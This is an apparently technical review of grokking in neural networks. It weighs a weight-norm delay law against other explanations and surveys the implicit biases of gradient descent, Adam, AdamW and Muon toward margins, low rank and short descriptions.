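T_mem and T_grok are the steps at which training and test accuracy pass 99 percent. The two norms are taken at memorization and after generalization, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". The rate γ is ηλ, the learning rate times the weight decay, for SGD and at least ηλ for AdamW. The reasoning is that the loss gradient nearly vanishes after memorization, so weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. The norm then shrinks exponentially, and the time it takes to fall from one level to another depends on the logarithm of their ratio.

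The derivation treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights near the memorizing solution. The paper calculates that this approximation is guaranteed to hold only for widths far above 2,000, but its transformers had a width of 128. The paper argues that the approximation holds anyway because the weight norm followed an exponential curve almost perfectly. This is weak evidence, since the norm can shrink smoothly even when the outputs are far from linear in the weights.

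The evidence comes from 293 training runs: 258 on modular addition, 20 on modular multiplication and 15 on sparse parity. The main fits are for addition. R² is the share of the variation that a straight line explains, and r is the correlation.

| What varied | Reported fit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, from 0.1 to 1.0 | R² = 0.97 | Time to generalize fell from 12,700 to 2,100 steps |
| Learning rate, from 0.002 to 0.0001 | R² = 0.92 | Time to generalize rose from 840 to about 100,000 steps |
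| Modulus, from 53 to 127 | r = 0.91 | Delay fell from 2,086 to 585 steps as the ratio of squared norms fell from 28.5 to 7.5 |

The formula predicts the direction of the change correctly in all three cases, but it often gets the size wrong. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 20 made generalization take about 120 times as long, while the formula predicts 20 times as long at a fixed norm ratio. With a modulus of 97, the delay for multiplication was about 3.5 times the delay for addition. The paper attributes this to a larger norm ratio, but the logarithm of the ratio was only about 20 percent larger.

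The predicted delays for the different moduli also match a shrinkage rate of 0.002 per step, although the paper reports a fitted rate of about 0.00145. With the fitted rate, the predicted delay for addition with a modulus of 97 would be about 1,820 steps, nearly double the measured 950. In a separate test on 60 seeds, the formula's predictions were off by 35 percent on average and were too long for 57 of the seeds.

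The paper also claims to prove that any delay requires the norm to be higher at memorization than after generalization. Its runs with a weight decay of 2 appear to contradict this. Three of the ten networks generalized, after more than 40,000 steps on average, yet the average squared norm was 599 at memorization and 602 after generalization. At a weight decay of 0.01, no network generalized within 15,000 steps, but this is uninformative because the result at 0.1 suggests that such a network would need over 100,000.

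The total norm may predict the delay imperfectly partly because only some of it matters. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, exactly solves the training of linear models with momentum. In these models, some directions in weight space affect predictions on the training data, some affect predictions only on unseen inputs, and some affect no predictions. Once the model fits the training data, weight decay slowly shrinks the weights in the last two kinds of direction, but test error improves only through the directions that affect unseen inputs. The delay is about (1 − β)/(ηλ′) times the logarithm of how far the weights must shrink in the directions that affect unseen inputs, where β is the momentum.

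In a synthetic model, Kim changed the size of this component without changing any training prediction, and the delay shifted by the predicted logarithm. Because the experiment altered the component directly, it is better causal evidence than a correlation between norm and delay. On modular addition, the delay also scaled with (1 − β)/(ηλ′) almost exactly as predicted. But Kim's theory does not cover the learning of new features, the sudden jump in test accuracy, or grokking without weight decay.

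### Delay without weight decay

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, give a solvable model of grokking without weight decay. Each example has a label y, either 1 or −1. One core feature equals εy, so it always reveals the label, but it is faint when ε is small. There are also d noise features that have nothing to do with the label. The model's output is

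f(x) = uv·εy + w·z

where z holds the noise features and u, v and w are weights. The core feature contributes c = εuv to the correct answer, and the test accuracy is Φ(c/‖w‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Generalizing well therefore requires c to be large compared with the noise weights.

With a limited number of training examples, some noise features correlate with the labels by chance. The noise weights quickly fit these correlations, which makes training accuracy high. The core contribution grows slowly because its growth rate is proportional to ε and to its current size. With n examples and d noise features, the time scale is 1/(2ε(1 − d/n)). In one experiment with 400 examples, 360 noise features and ε = 0.01, this comes to 500 units of training time, and the delay is longer if the core contribution starts smaller. The model still reached perfect test accuracy without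 weight decay.

Weight decay can only lower the final core contribution here. That contribution settles at 1 − λ′/(ε(1 − d/n)), or at zero if that is negative. The model needs a core contribution of about 0.83 to reach 95 percent test accuracy, so any λ′ above roughly 0.00017 prevents it, and at λ′ = 0.001 the contribution falls to zero. With a signal ten times as strong, the model can reach 95 percent even at λ′ = 0.001.

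The norm also rises as this model generalizes, whereas the causal claim requires it to fall. When ε is 0.01, u and v must each reach 10 to make c equal to 1, which gives a squared norm of 200. The noise weights that fit the training data have a squared norm of only about 9. Weight decay therefore opposes the late shift to generalization, because the circuit for the useful feature is inefficient.

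Gning and Dohmatob prove this result only for fewer noise features than examples, which limits how far it applies to networks with many parameters. In that case, the noise features can't fit the labels exactly. Training accuracy can be high, but some loss remains, and that loss makes the core feature grow. When there are more noise features than examples, they can fit all the labels, so the core feature stops growing and test accuracy stays near chance. Generalization can therefore be delayed without weight decay, but the model doesn't provide another way to choose between two perfect fits.

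### Slow features and numerical failure

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar et al., 2024) also explains the delay by slow feature learning. In the "lazy" regime, the weights move so little that the network keeps roughly its initial features and only changes how it combines them, which can be enough to fit the training data. Later, in the "rich" regime, the network learns new features that suit the task. Gning and Dohmatob summarize the delay as depending on how well the initial features match the task and how fast the network learns new ones. Kumar and colleagues also showed that grokking can occur without regularization.

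This account conflicts with the delay law's assumption that the network's outputs are linear in its weights. Such a network is in the lazy regime, where features stay fixed. If generalization begins when the network leaves that regime, a linear approximation around the memorizing solution can at best describe the period before generalization. The rotation algorithm for modular addition supports this objection because it depends on embeddings the network learns during training.

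If some loss remains after memorization, a network without weight decay can keep learning from it. Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make it exactly zero on a computer. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens once the correct answer's logit exceeds each of the others by about 17. The exponentials of the wrong answers are then too small to change the sum in the softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities. Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this softmax collapse. They found that it can stop networks from grokking without regularization, and that a numerically safer softmax lets them generalize. In such experiments, weight decay may help partly by keeping the logits small enough for training to continue, which is a separate effect from favoring a low-norm rule.

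Penalties on other quantities can also produce grokking. According to Gning and Dohmatob, Notsawo and colleagues (2025) extended the regularization account to penalties that favor sparse weights or low-rank matrices, which have few independent rows, and showed that a falling parameter norm is not a universal sign of generalization. The failure of the L1 penalty in Nanda and colleagues' experiments suggests that a penalty works only when it is small for the general rule, so no single norm is likely to suit every task.

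### Holding the norm fixed

A more direct test would control the norm and see whether the delay changes. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, attempt something close to this. They come from the same team as the delay law, but they argue that the important quantity is the spectral entropy of the network's activations. To compute it, they measure how the activations before the output layer vary across examples and divide this variation into independent directions. If p_k is the share of the variation in direction k, and there are D directions, the normalized entropy is

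H = −Σ p_k log p_k / log D

The measure equals 1 when the variation is spread evenly over all directions and 0 when it lies in just one direction. In ten transformers trained on addition modulo 97, it fell from about 0.78 to about 0.61 by the time the networks generalized.

Mixing 10 percent of another example's activations into each example's activations during training slowed the fall in entropy. The networks then generalized 5,020 steps later than the baseline average of 14,360 steps. In 30 further runs, the weights were also rescaled so that their norm followed the same path as in the unmodified networks. Of these, 28 generalized, on average 8,304 steps later than the baseline. A difference in norm therefore can't explain the delay.

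This shows that something besides the norm affects timing, but not that the norm has no effect. Truong and colleagues never changed the norm while leaving the activations alone. The delay was also longer when they added rescaling to the mixing, so rescaling may have had its own effect. Mixing activations also corrupts the signal to the output layer, which could slow learning regardless of what happens to the entropy. They acknowledge that such side effects are possible and do not claim to have fully established causation.

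Low entropy is not enough for generalization either. In a network without attention, entropy fell to 0.15, yet test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. In the transformers, falling entropy correlated closely with growing alignment between the activations and the waves of the rotation algorithm. Entropy therefore probably measures how far the algorithm has formed, which does not explain why the network forms it. All of these runs used a weight decay of 1, which may have supplied the pressure to form it.

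Their norm measurements are a bigger problem for the delay law. On average, the norm rose during memorization and then leveled off, whereas it fell sharply in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, which used nearly the same architecture, learning rate and weight decay. One clear difference is that these networks trained on 20 percent of the table instead of 50 percent. Weight decay alone would have shrunk the weights to almost nothing in 14,000 steps. The loss gradient must have kept offsetting the decay, which contradicts the delay law's assumption that the gradient vanishes after memorization.

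### The disagreement over sparse parity

In sparse parity, the input is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether an even or odd number of a few particular bits are 1. The network has to learn which bits matter. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill and colleagues, 2023) reports grokking on this task in two-layer networks, as a sparse generalizing subnetwork competes with a dense memorizing one. The delay-law preprint found no grokking with a three-bit rule and inputs of 20, 30 or 40 bits. In all 15 runs, test accuracy passed 95 percent no later than training accuracy did, and with 40-bit inputs it passed that level 120 steps earlier on average.

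The amount of training data probably explains the difference, which can't be due to depth because both sets of networks had two layers. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* describes its parity data as abundant and suggests that the network learned the rule directly, without first memorizing the training examples. Merrill and colleagues' networks contained a memorizing subnetwork, so their training set must have been small enough to memorize. The delay-law runs also used a strong weight decay of 1, which may have discouraged memorization. Varying the training set size and the weight decay in the same network would test both explanations.

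The preprint counts the 15 runs as a success for its theory because the squared norm rose after training accuracy passed the threshold, for example from 141 to 231 with 20 bits. But these networks had already generalized at that point, so the runs provide no memorizing solution whose norm could be compared with that of the general one. They therefore can't test whether a delay requires the norm to fall. Merrill and colleagues' results also suggest that the total norm could be misleading here, since the norms of a few particular neurons grew before the network generalized.

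### One driver among several

A falling weight norm is not necessary for delayed generalization. Networks can grok without weight decay, and in Gning and Dohmatob's model the norm rises as the model generalizes. A falling norm is also not sufficient. In the delay-law experiments, with SGD in place of AdamW at the same settings, weight decay shrank the weights almost to zero before the network had memorized its data.

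A narrower claim still holds, which is that weak weight decay will eventually take a network to the general rule if the network already fits its data exactly and a path of falling norm leads there along the zero-loss set. The evidence that weight decay affects which solution a network ends up with is also stronger than the evidence that the norm ratio sets the length of the delay. Slow feature learning and rounding errors can explain why a network takes a long time to find a rule, but they don't easily explain ungrokking, in which networks lost a rule they had already learned.

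## Does gradient descent favor low-norm solutions without weight decay?

In simple, mathematically solvable cases, gradient descent favors low-norm solutions even without weight decay. With a squared-error loss, training from zero ends at the exact fit with the smallest norm. With cross-entropy, the norm grows without limit, and training favors solutions that produce large logits relative to their norm. Varma and colleagues call this property efficiency, and they suspected that an implicit bias of this kind explains grokking without weight decay. However, Adam favors solutions that are small in a different norm, and reuse may have no advantage under that norm.

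### Linear regression and a shared feature

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) starts from the known fact that, in linear regression with more weights than examples, many settings of the weights fit the data exactly, and gradient descent from zero converges to the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. The gradient for each example is its error multiplied by its input, so every step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. Any other exact fit differs from this one by a vector perpendicular to all the training inputs. Gradient descent never adds such a vector, and adding one would increase the norm.

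A small example shows how this can favor reuse. Suppose N examples all have the target 1. Each example has one feature that it shares with all the others and one private feature that no other example has, and both features equal 1. The model puts a weight a on the shared feature and, by symmetry, the same weight b on every private feature. It fits the data if

a + b = 1

The model is a lookup table with one entry per example when the shared weight a is 0 and each private weight b is 1, and a general rule when a = 1 and b = 0. The squared norm, a² + Nb², is N for the table and 1 for the rule. Among solutions with a + b = 1, it is smallest at a = N/(N+1) and b = 1/(N+1). For 100 examples, a is about 0.99 and b is about 0.01, so the model outputs about 0.99 for a new example with an unfamiliar private feature.

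Gradient descent reaches this solution because the gradient for the shared weight sums the errors of all N examples, while the gradient for a private weight contains only one example's error. The shared weight therefore moves N times as fast from the first step.

The result depends on starting from zero. A model that starts with a = 0 and b = 1 already fits the data, so the gradient is zero and it keeps its lookup table. Weak weight decay would slowly move it to nearly the reusing solution. As Lyu and Li (2019) note in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, gradient descent on linear least squares converges to the exact fit closest to its starting point. Without weight decay, training on squared error can favor reuse while the model is learning, but in this linear setting it can't undo memorization afterwards.

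### The maximum-margin theorem

With two classes, labeled 1 and −1, the cross-entropy loss on an example with input x and label y is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y(w·x) is the example's margin and w is the list of weights. The margin is positive if the classifier gets the example right. A dataset's margin is the smallest margin among its examples, and its normalized margin is that margin divided by ‖w‖.

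The data are linearly separable if some w gives every example a positive margin. Scaling up such a w keeps lowering the loss, so without weight decay the norm grows without limit. The predicted classes depend only on the direction of w, however, and Soudry and colleagues prove that this direction converges. After t steps,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and otherwise grows no faster than log log t. The direction of w therefore approaches that of ŵ, which has the largest possible normalized margin.

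This happens because a training example with a large margin m contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−m). As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient, and the direction of the weights approaches a combination of those examples alone. The maximum-margin separator is the combination that gives them all the same margin. In the shared-feature example, every margin is a + b, so the ratio of a to b again approaches N to 1.

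This result holds for any starting point, unlike the one for least squares. Soudry and colleagues cite an earlier result by Rosset and colleagues (2004) on minimizing the logistic loss plus an L2 penalty. As the strength of the penalty goes to zero, the solution approaches the same maximum-margin direction. So for linear classifiers, training without weight decay eventually favors the same direction as training with very weak decay.

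The theorem does not guarantee that the maximum-margin separator classifies new examples correctly. When it misclassifies one, the growing norm increases its confidence in the wrong label, so test loss can rise while test accuracy improves. Soudry and colleagues saw this in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 without regularization. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, its validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18, while its validation error fell from 9.1 to 8.9 percent.

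### A slow correction

The distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t, while the training loss shrinks like 1/t. Training for a million steps instead of a thousand only halves the distance. The small gain on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this slow convergence, although the experiment can't show that a larger margin caused it.

The slow rate matters most if a network memorizes first. Suppose that, in the shared-feature example with 100 examples, the private weights already give each example a margin of 5 while the shared weight is zero. The shared weight then accounts for about 99 percent of any further increase in the margin, so it doesn't become about equal to each private weight until the margin reaches 10. Because the gradient shrinks exponentially with the margin, raising the margin from 5 to 10 takes more than 140 times as long as raising it from 0 to 5 by the same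 training.

In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding would stop the process at a margin of about 17, when the shared weight would supply only 70 percent of the margin. The private weights never shrink, whereas weight decay would shrink them exponentially.

The slow logarithmic rate is less of a problem if the network has not memorized first. Starting from zero, the shared weight is N times as large as a private weight after a single step, and the ratio stays the same for the rest of training. The rate describes how slowly gradient descent corrects a wrong direction, but we can infer little from it about which direction gradient descent takes early in training.

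### Networks with several layers

Lyu and Li extend the margin result to homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. Networks of L layers have this property if they use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and have no bias terms, the constants that many networks add to each neuron's input. The normalized margin is then

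γ(θ) = min_n y_n f(θ; x_n) / ‖θ‖^L

where f is the network's output and the minimum runs over the training examples. It measures the output that the network gets from its norm on its worst example, so a solution with a larger normalized margin is more efficient in nearly the sense of Varma and colleagues.

Lyu and Li assume that the training loss eventually falls low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases, and the gap between it and the true normalized margin shrinks to zero. They prove this for infinitely small training steps, and for ordinary gradient descent if the network is smooth. Any direction the weights approach is also a KKT point of the problem of minimizing ‖θ‖² while keeping every margin at 1 or more. This means it satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum: roughly,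 no small change would lower the norm without breaking a constraint.

Those conditions guarantee the largest possible margin for a linear classifier, but not for a deeper network, and Lyu and Li say it is easy to construct cases in which gradient descent doesn't reach it. A network that has memorized its data could therefore approach a memorizing solution that is only locally efficient, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will ever leave that solution, even if a general rule with a much larger normalized margin exists.

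Bias terms break homogeneity, and Lyu and Li left open whether the result extends to networks with bias terms, although the normalized margin also rose in their experiment with such a network. They also did not prove that the weights converge to a single direction. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) later proved this for gradient descent on a broad class of homogeneous networks, according to *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026).

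The margin grows slowly here too. Lyu and Li trained an image classifier on handwritten digits with a constant learning rate, and its normalized margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012. By then the loss was below 10^(−800), far smaller than any positive number that standard 64-bit arithmetic can represent. Ordinary training would have stopped improving the margin long before that point.

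### Margin maximization in modular addition

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, show that the margin alone can determine which algorithm is best for a network. They study addition modulo a prime p in a network with one hidden layer, whose neurons square their input. For the numbers r and s, the logit of answer c is

f_c(r, s) = Σ_i (u_i(r) + v_i(s))² w_i(c)

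where the sum runs over the neurons, u_i and v_i are neuron i's input weights, and w_i holds its output weights.

If the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, then in every solution with the largest normalized margin, the input and output weights of each neuron are waves of a single frequency, and each frequency appears in at least one neuron. Nanda and colleagues found the same kind of trigonometric features in their transformers. Other weights that don't use such waves also compute every sum correctly, but with a smaller margin.

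Because the margin depends on the worst example, Morwani and colleagues' proof replaces the worst case with an average over all examples. The symmetry of addition suggests giving every example the same weight. With a suitable weighting of the wrong answers too, the average splits into one term per neuron. They can then find the weights that give a single neuron the largest average margin for its norm, which are waves of one frequency. Finally, they combine neurons so that all examples have the same margin. The average then equals the worst case, so no other network of the same norm can have a larger margin.

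The proof uses an unusual norm that sums the cubes of the neurons' norms instead of their squares. A neuron's output also grows with the cube of its weights, so this norm is the same whether one large neuron or several small ones produce a given total output. The ordinary norm is lower with one large neuron. This may partly explain why the transformers of Nanda and colleagues used only three to five frequencies, although they also had a different architecture.

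Networks trained on addition modulo 71 with a small explicit penalty learned the predicted waves. They included a ReLU network with an ordinary L2 penalty, a case the theorem does not cover. The network with squared activations approached the maximum margin the theory predicts.

The theorem provides limited evidence about memorization because it assumes that the network trains on the full table of sums. It therefore compares different ways of computing the whole table, rather than comparing a general rule with a list of some of the answers. It also describes the global optimum of a loss with a vanishingly small penalty, while Lyu and Li guarantee only a KKT point for gradient descent without a penalty. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained without weight decay apparently never formed the trigonometric algorithm. If that algorithm also has the largest margin in a transformer, gradient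 descent did not find the largest-margin solution in the time available.

### Adam and the largest weight

Adam changes the result because it divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradients. When the gradients are steady, their size cancels out, and each weight moves up or down by about the learning rate, depending on the sign of its gradient.

In the shared-feature example, the shared weight has an N times larger gradient, but idealized sign-based updates don't depend on gradient size, so both weights rise together until a = b = 1/2 for every N. A new example gets an output of 1/2 even if the model has trained on a million others. A classifier that uses only the sign of the output would still get it right, but the lookup table still supplies half of the output on each training example.

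This solution also minimizes the size of the largest weight, which is itself a norm, called the max-norm or ℓ∞ norm. A table with a million private weights of 1 has the same max-norm as a table with ten, or as the general rule. The argument for a critical dataset size relied on the table's norm growing with the dataset, but its max-norm stays the same.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam has this bias for linear classifiers. On separable data, Adam converges to the classifier with the largest max-norm margin, which is the smallest margin of any example divided by the largest absolute weight. For many decreasing learning rates, it converges in polynomial time, faster than gradient descent. Gronich and Vardi extend the result to smooth homogeneous networks with two classes, assuming that the direction of the weights converges with a positive margin and that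 the learning rate decays fast enough. As with gradient descent, the guarantee is only convergence to a KKT point.

They also cover Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices. Muon takes a running average of a matrix's gradients and makes all its singular values equal, so that every independent direction in the matrix gets a step of the same size. It favors a large margin relative to the spectral norm, which is the most that any of the network's weight matrices can stretch a vector. In an experiment on 2,048 handwritten digits, each optimizer did best on the margin that the theory says it favors: gradient descent with normalized steps on the Euclidean margin, Adam and a sign-based method called Signum on the max-norm margin, and Muon on the spectral margin.

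In the shared-feature example, Muon favors reuse as strongly as gradient descent does. The model has one output, so its weight matrix is a single row, whose spectral norm equals its Euclidean norm. The effect is harder to predict with many outputs. If a common pattern and a rare one occupy separate directions of the matrix, Muon takes steps of the same size in both, much as sign-based updates do for individual weights.

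Most of these results on Adam leave out the tiny constant ε in its update rule. An earlier analysis that included ε found that Adam eventually favors the Euclidean margin, because the gradients become much smaller than ε and Adam's division no longer cancels their size. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, show that both results can hold at different times in the same run.

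The analysis covers learning rates that fall in proportion to t^(−s), for s between 1/3 and 1. The updates stop being sign-like after a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε)^(1/(1−s)), when the classifier still nearly maximizes the max-norm margin. It takes about ε^(−C/(1−s)) steps, where C is a positive constant that the theory does not determine, to reach a fixed Euclidean margin larger than that of any classifier with the best max-norm margin. With the common setting ε = 10^(−8) and s = 1/2, the updates stop being sign-like after about 340 steps times a constant, and the larger Euclidean margin takes about 10^(16C) steps.

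The gap is so large because the weights already have a large norm when the updates change. Turning the weights in a new direction requires moving them a distance comparable to their norm, and by then the distance they travel grows only logarithmically with the sum of the learning rates. This late turn can improve or worsen accuracy on new examples, depending on the data, so Fan and Szepesvári connect it to grokking and its reverse. In practice, a linear classifier trained with Adam may keep its max-norm bias for the whole run.

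### Weight decay in AdamW

AdamW adds weight decay, but this decay also limits the size of the largest weight. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if full-batch AdamW converges, it ends at a KKT point of the problem of minimizing the loss with every weight at most 1/λ in absolute value. The bound arises because when a weight stops moving, its decay λ|θ| must balance Adam's normalized step, which averages at most 1.

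In the shared-feature example with the logistic loss, increasing either a or b lowers the loss, so AdamW raises both to 1/λ. The lookup table therefore supplies half of each logit, whatever the value of N. Gradient descent with an L2 penalty would instead make a exactly N times b. For this dataset, whether weight decay favors reuse depends on the optimizer.

The theorem is hard to reconcile with the grokking experiments, in which AdamW removed a lookup table during full-batch training. The most likely explanation is that the example gives every memorized item its own weight. In a real network many items have to share weights, so memorizing more of them may require a larger max-norm. The experiments may also have stopped before AdamW converged.

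Xie and Li tested the limit on a small two-layer transformer trained to predict news text. With weight decays of 1 and 2, the theoretical limits are 1 and 1/2. The weights stayed within these limits under three settings of AdamW's running averages, but not under PyTorch's default setting. At a weight decay of 0.1, typical for language models, the limit would be 10, which few weights are likely to approach. If no weight reaches the limit, it exerts no pressure, and the theorem implies only that AdamW finds a stationary point of the loss.

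### Small batches and language models

Language models train on small batches of their data, which weakens the max-norm result. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, run with one example per step, converges to the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin. In general, the norm that per-sample Adam favors depends on the data. Signum, by contrast, keeps its max-norm bias at any batch size.

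The shared-feature example shows how this can happen. With one example per step, the shared weight gets a gradient at every step, but each private weight gets one only every N steps. Suppose Adam averages squared gradients over much more than N steps. A private weight's average is then N times smaller than the shared weight's, and its square root is √N times smaller, so each time a private weight gets a gradient, it moves √N times as far as the shared weight does in one step. Over N steps the shared weight moves N units and the private weight only √N, so the ratio of a to b is √N to 1.

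Signum uses only the sign of a running average of past gradients. After one positive gradient, this average stays positive as it shrinks, so a private weight keeps rising as fast as the shared one.

| Training rule | Shared weight a | Private weight b | a for N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero | N/(N+1) | 1/(N+1) | 0.99 |
| Adam, full batch (idealized) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Adam, one example per step | √N/(√N+1) | 1/(√N+1) | 0.91 |
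| Signum, one example per step | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |

If a private feature appears less than once per Adam averaging window, about 1,000 steps by default, the shared weight's advantage again grows in proportion to N. Many details in a language model's training data are at least that rare, so Adam may favor reuse more than the full-batch theorems suggest. Xie and Li likewise expect AdamW not to reach its limit of 1/λ when gradients are very noisy.

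The margin theorems also assume that the model classifies every training example correctly. A language model in pretraining does not achieve this, because the same words can continue in many different ways, so the theorems don't predict which solution its training would eventually approach. The difference in speed between shared and private weights is more relevant, because it applies from the first step and doesn't require a perfect fit.

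## Does a small weight norm mean a short description?

A small weight norm does not by itself imply a short description, although the argument that weight decay favors compact algorithms assumes it does. A commenter under *Inductive biases stick around* objected that people in machine learning use "simple" both for smooth functions and for functions with a short description. A random walk in small steps is smooth in the sense that it never jumps far, but it takes many bits to record. A tall square wave can be described in a few bits even though it jumps. The commenter argued that an L2 penalty makes a function smoother without shortening its description, while quantization, which rounds the weights to a coarser grid, shortens the description without making the function smoother.

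The commenter added that it would not be enough for smooth functions to tend to be compressible, because mesa-optimizers are one kind of compressible function and SGD could find a different kind.

### Smaller weights and fewer bits

Suppose a three-layer ReLU network without bias terms has memorized a thousand examples, and we halve all its weights. The norm halves and every logit shrinks to an eighth of its size, so the outputs change less when the inputs change. But the network still ranks the classes in the same order and has all thousand answers memorized. In binary floating-point arithmetic, halving a weight normally changes only its exponent, so the description is just as long.

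DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, give a simple formula for the information that one positive weight can hold:

I = log₂(r/δ)

Here r is the largest value the weight can take and δ is its precision. With a range of 1 and a precision of 0.001, the weight holds about 10 bits. Halving the range saves one bit if the precision stays fixed, but rescaling halves both r and δ, so it saves nothing. Weight decay limits only the range, so a network can still store information in the fine digits of small weights. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) note in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* that a network could in principle encode an entire text corpus in a single weight.

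Even at fixed precision, the squared penalty is a poor guide to the number of bits. Halving a weight saves one bit whether it starts at 1 or 0.01, but it lowers the square by 0.75 in the first case and by only 0.000075 in the second. Weight decay therefore has little effect on small weights, even if they hold most of the information.

*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) derives a closer link by treating the weights as independent random draws and using the entropy of their distribution to approximate the network's description length. If the distribution is normal, lowering the entropy also lowers the L2 norm. But shuffling all the weights would destroy whatever the network computes without changing this entropy, so the approximation can't distinguish a network that has learned an algorithm from one with the same weights in random order.

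### Weights that multiply each other

Weight decay does more to simplify a network when its weights multiply each other. Suppose the output depends on two weights, u and v, only through their product p = uv. The penalty is (λ′/2)(u² + v²), and

u² + v² = (|u| − |v|)² + 2|p|

For a given product p = uv, the penalty is smallest when |u| = |v|, where it equals λ′|p|. The squared penalty on each weight therefore acts as an absolute-value penalty on the product. Unlike a squared penalty, whose slope vanishes near zero, an absolute-value penalty keeps a slope of λ′, so it can push a weak connection all the way to zero.

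For example, let the loss be ½(p − s)², where p is the strength of a connection and s is the value that fits the data best. With λ′ = 0.1, a single weight under a squared penalty settles at s/1.1, which is 0.91 for s = 1 and 0.045 for s = 0.05. The product of two weights settles at s − 0.1, or at zero if s is below 0.1, so the strong connection ends up at 0.9 and the weak one at zero.

This effect can begin long before training has converged. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to p, then under gradient descent with tiny steps

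du/dt = −gv − λ′u and dv/dt = −gu − λ′v

The terms with g cancel in the difference of squares, which leaves d(u² − v²)/dt = −2λ′(u² − v²). The two weights therefore approach equal size at a rate that depends only on the weight decay.

A similar calculation applies to a ReLU neuron, because multiplying its input weights by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. The penalty becomes proportional to the product of the input and output weight norms, so weight decay can switch off a whole neuron that contributes too little.

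### Weight decay and rank

*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) extends the argument to a product of two matrices. Squared penalties on both factors act like a penalty on the product's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This tends to set small singular values to zero, which lowers the product's rank. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but if its rank is 10, two thin matrices with 20,000 entries in total describe it exactly. Lowering the rank this far therefore shortens the matrix's description, provided that the precision of the entries stays fixed.

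Attention layers contain two such products. The query-key product determines how strongly each token attends to the others, and the value-projection product determines what information moves between them. Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters and measured the share of singular values needed to reach 95 percent of their sum. Stronger weight decay lowered this share for both products, and even the common setting of 0.1 lowered it noticeably compared with no decay. They found the same in a vision transformer. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the two factors of each product were nearly balanced, as the theory predicts. This balance shows that weight decay was acting like a nuclear-norm penalty, but it doesn't show that weight decay reduced the rank by much.

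The effect looks small in newer models at ordinary settings. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models and found that both products stayed close to full rank at a decay of 0.1. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but left the value-projection product close to full rank. They trained on 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues used 80, so shorter training might explain the difference. However, Han and colleagues also found nearly full-rank attention matrices in the fully trained OLMo-2 model of the same size.

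Lower rank also accounts for little of the benefit of weight decay in Kobayashi and colleagues' experiments. They varied the decay separately for the attention layers and the MLP layers, which process each token on its own. With the attention decay at 0.1, raising the MLP decay from 0 to 0.25 lowered perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, from 11.92 to 11.52. With the MLP decay at 0.25, raising the attention decay from 0 to 0.1 lowered perplexity only from 11.63 to 11.52, and raising the attention decay further to 0.25 increased perplexity to 11.58.

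### A theorem connecting norm and program length

The strongest theoretical link comes from Musat (2026), in *Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity K(s) of a string s is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on some fixed universal computer. Musat considers looped transformers, which apply the same block of weights repeatedly and feed each result back in until they halt. Every weight is a whole multiple of a smallest step δ. For long shortest programs, the smallest squared norm of a network that prints s is approximately

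‖θ‖² ≈ δ²K(s)/log₂ K(s)

and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(s) grows. The proof translates programs into networks and networks into programs.

To turn a program into a network, Musat combines a fixed network that simulates a universal computer with a mostly zero matrix that stores the program in the positions of its non-zero entries. Each position can encode several bits. For example, it takes about 8,500 bits to specify the order of 1,000 items, but a network can represent that order with 1,000 connections, one from each item to its place. For a program of n bits, each non-zero weight encodes about log₂ n bits, so the matrix needs about n/log₂ n of them. Each of these weights has the smallest possible size δ, so the squared norm is about δ²n/log₂ n.

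The reverse translation lists the position and value of each non-zero weight and adds a short program that simulates the network. A network with W non-zero weights has at most about 2W neurons after idle ones are removed, so each position takes on the order of log₂ W bits. With a compact code, the whole list takes about W log₂ W bits. Each non-zero weight adds at least δ² to the squared norm, so a network with a small norm can't have many non-zero weights.

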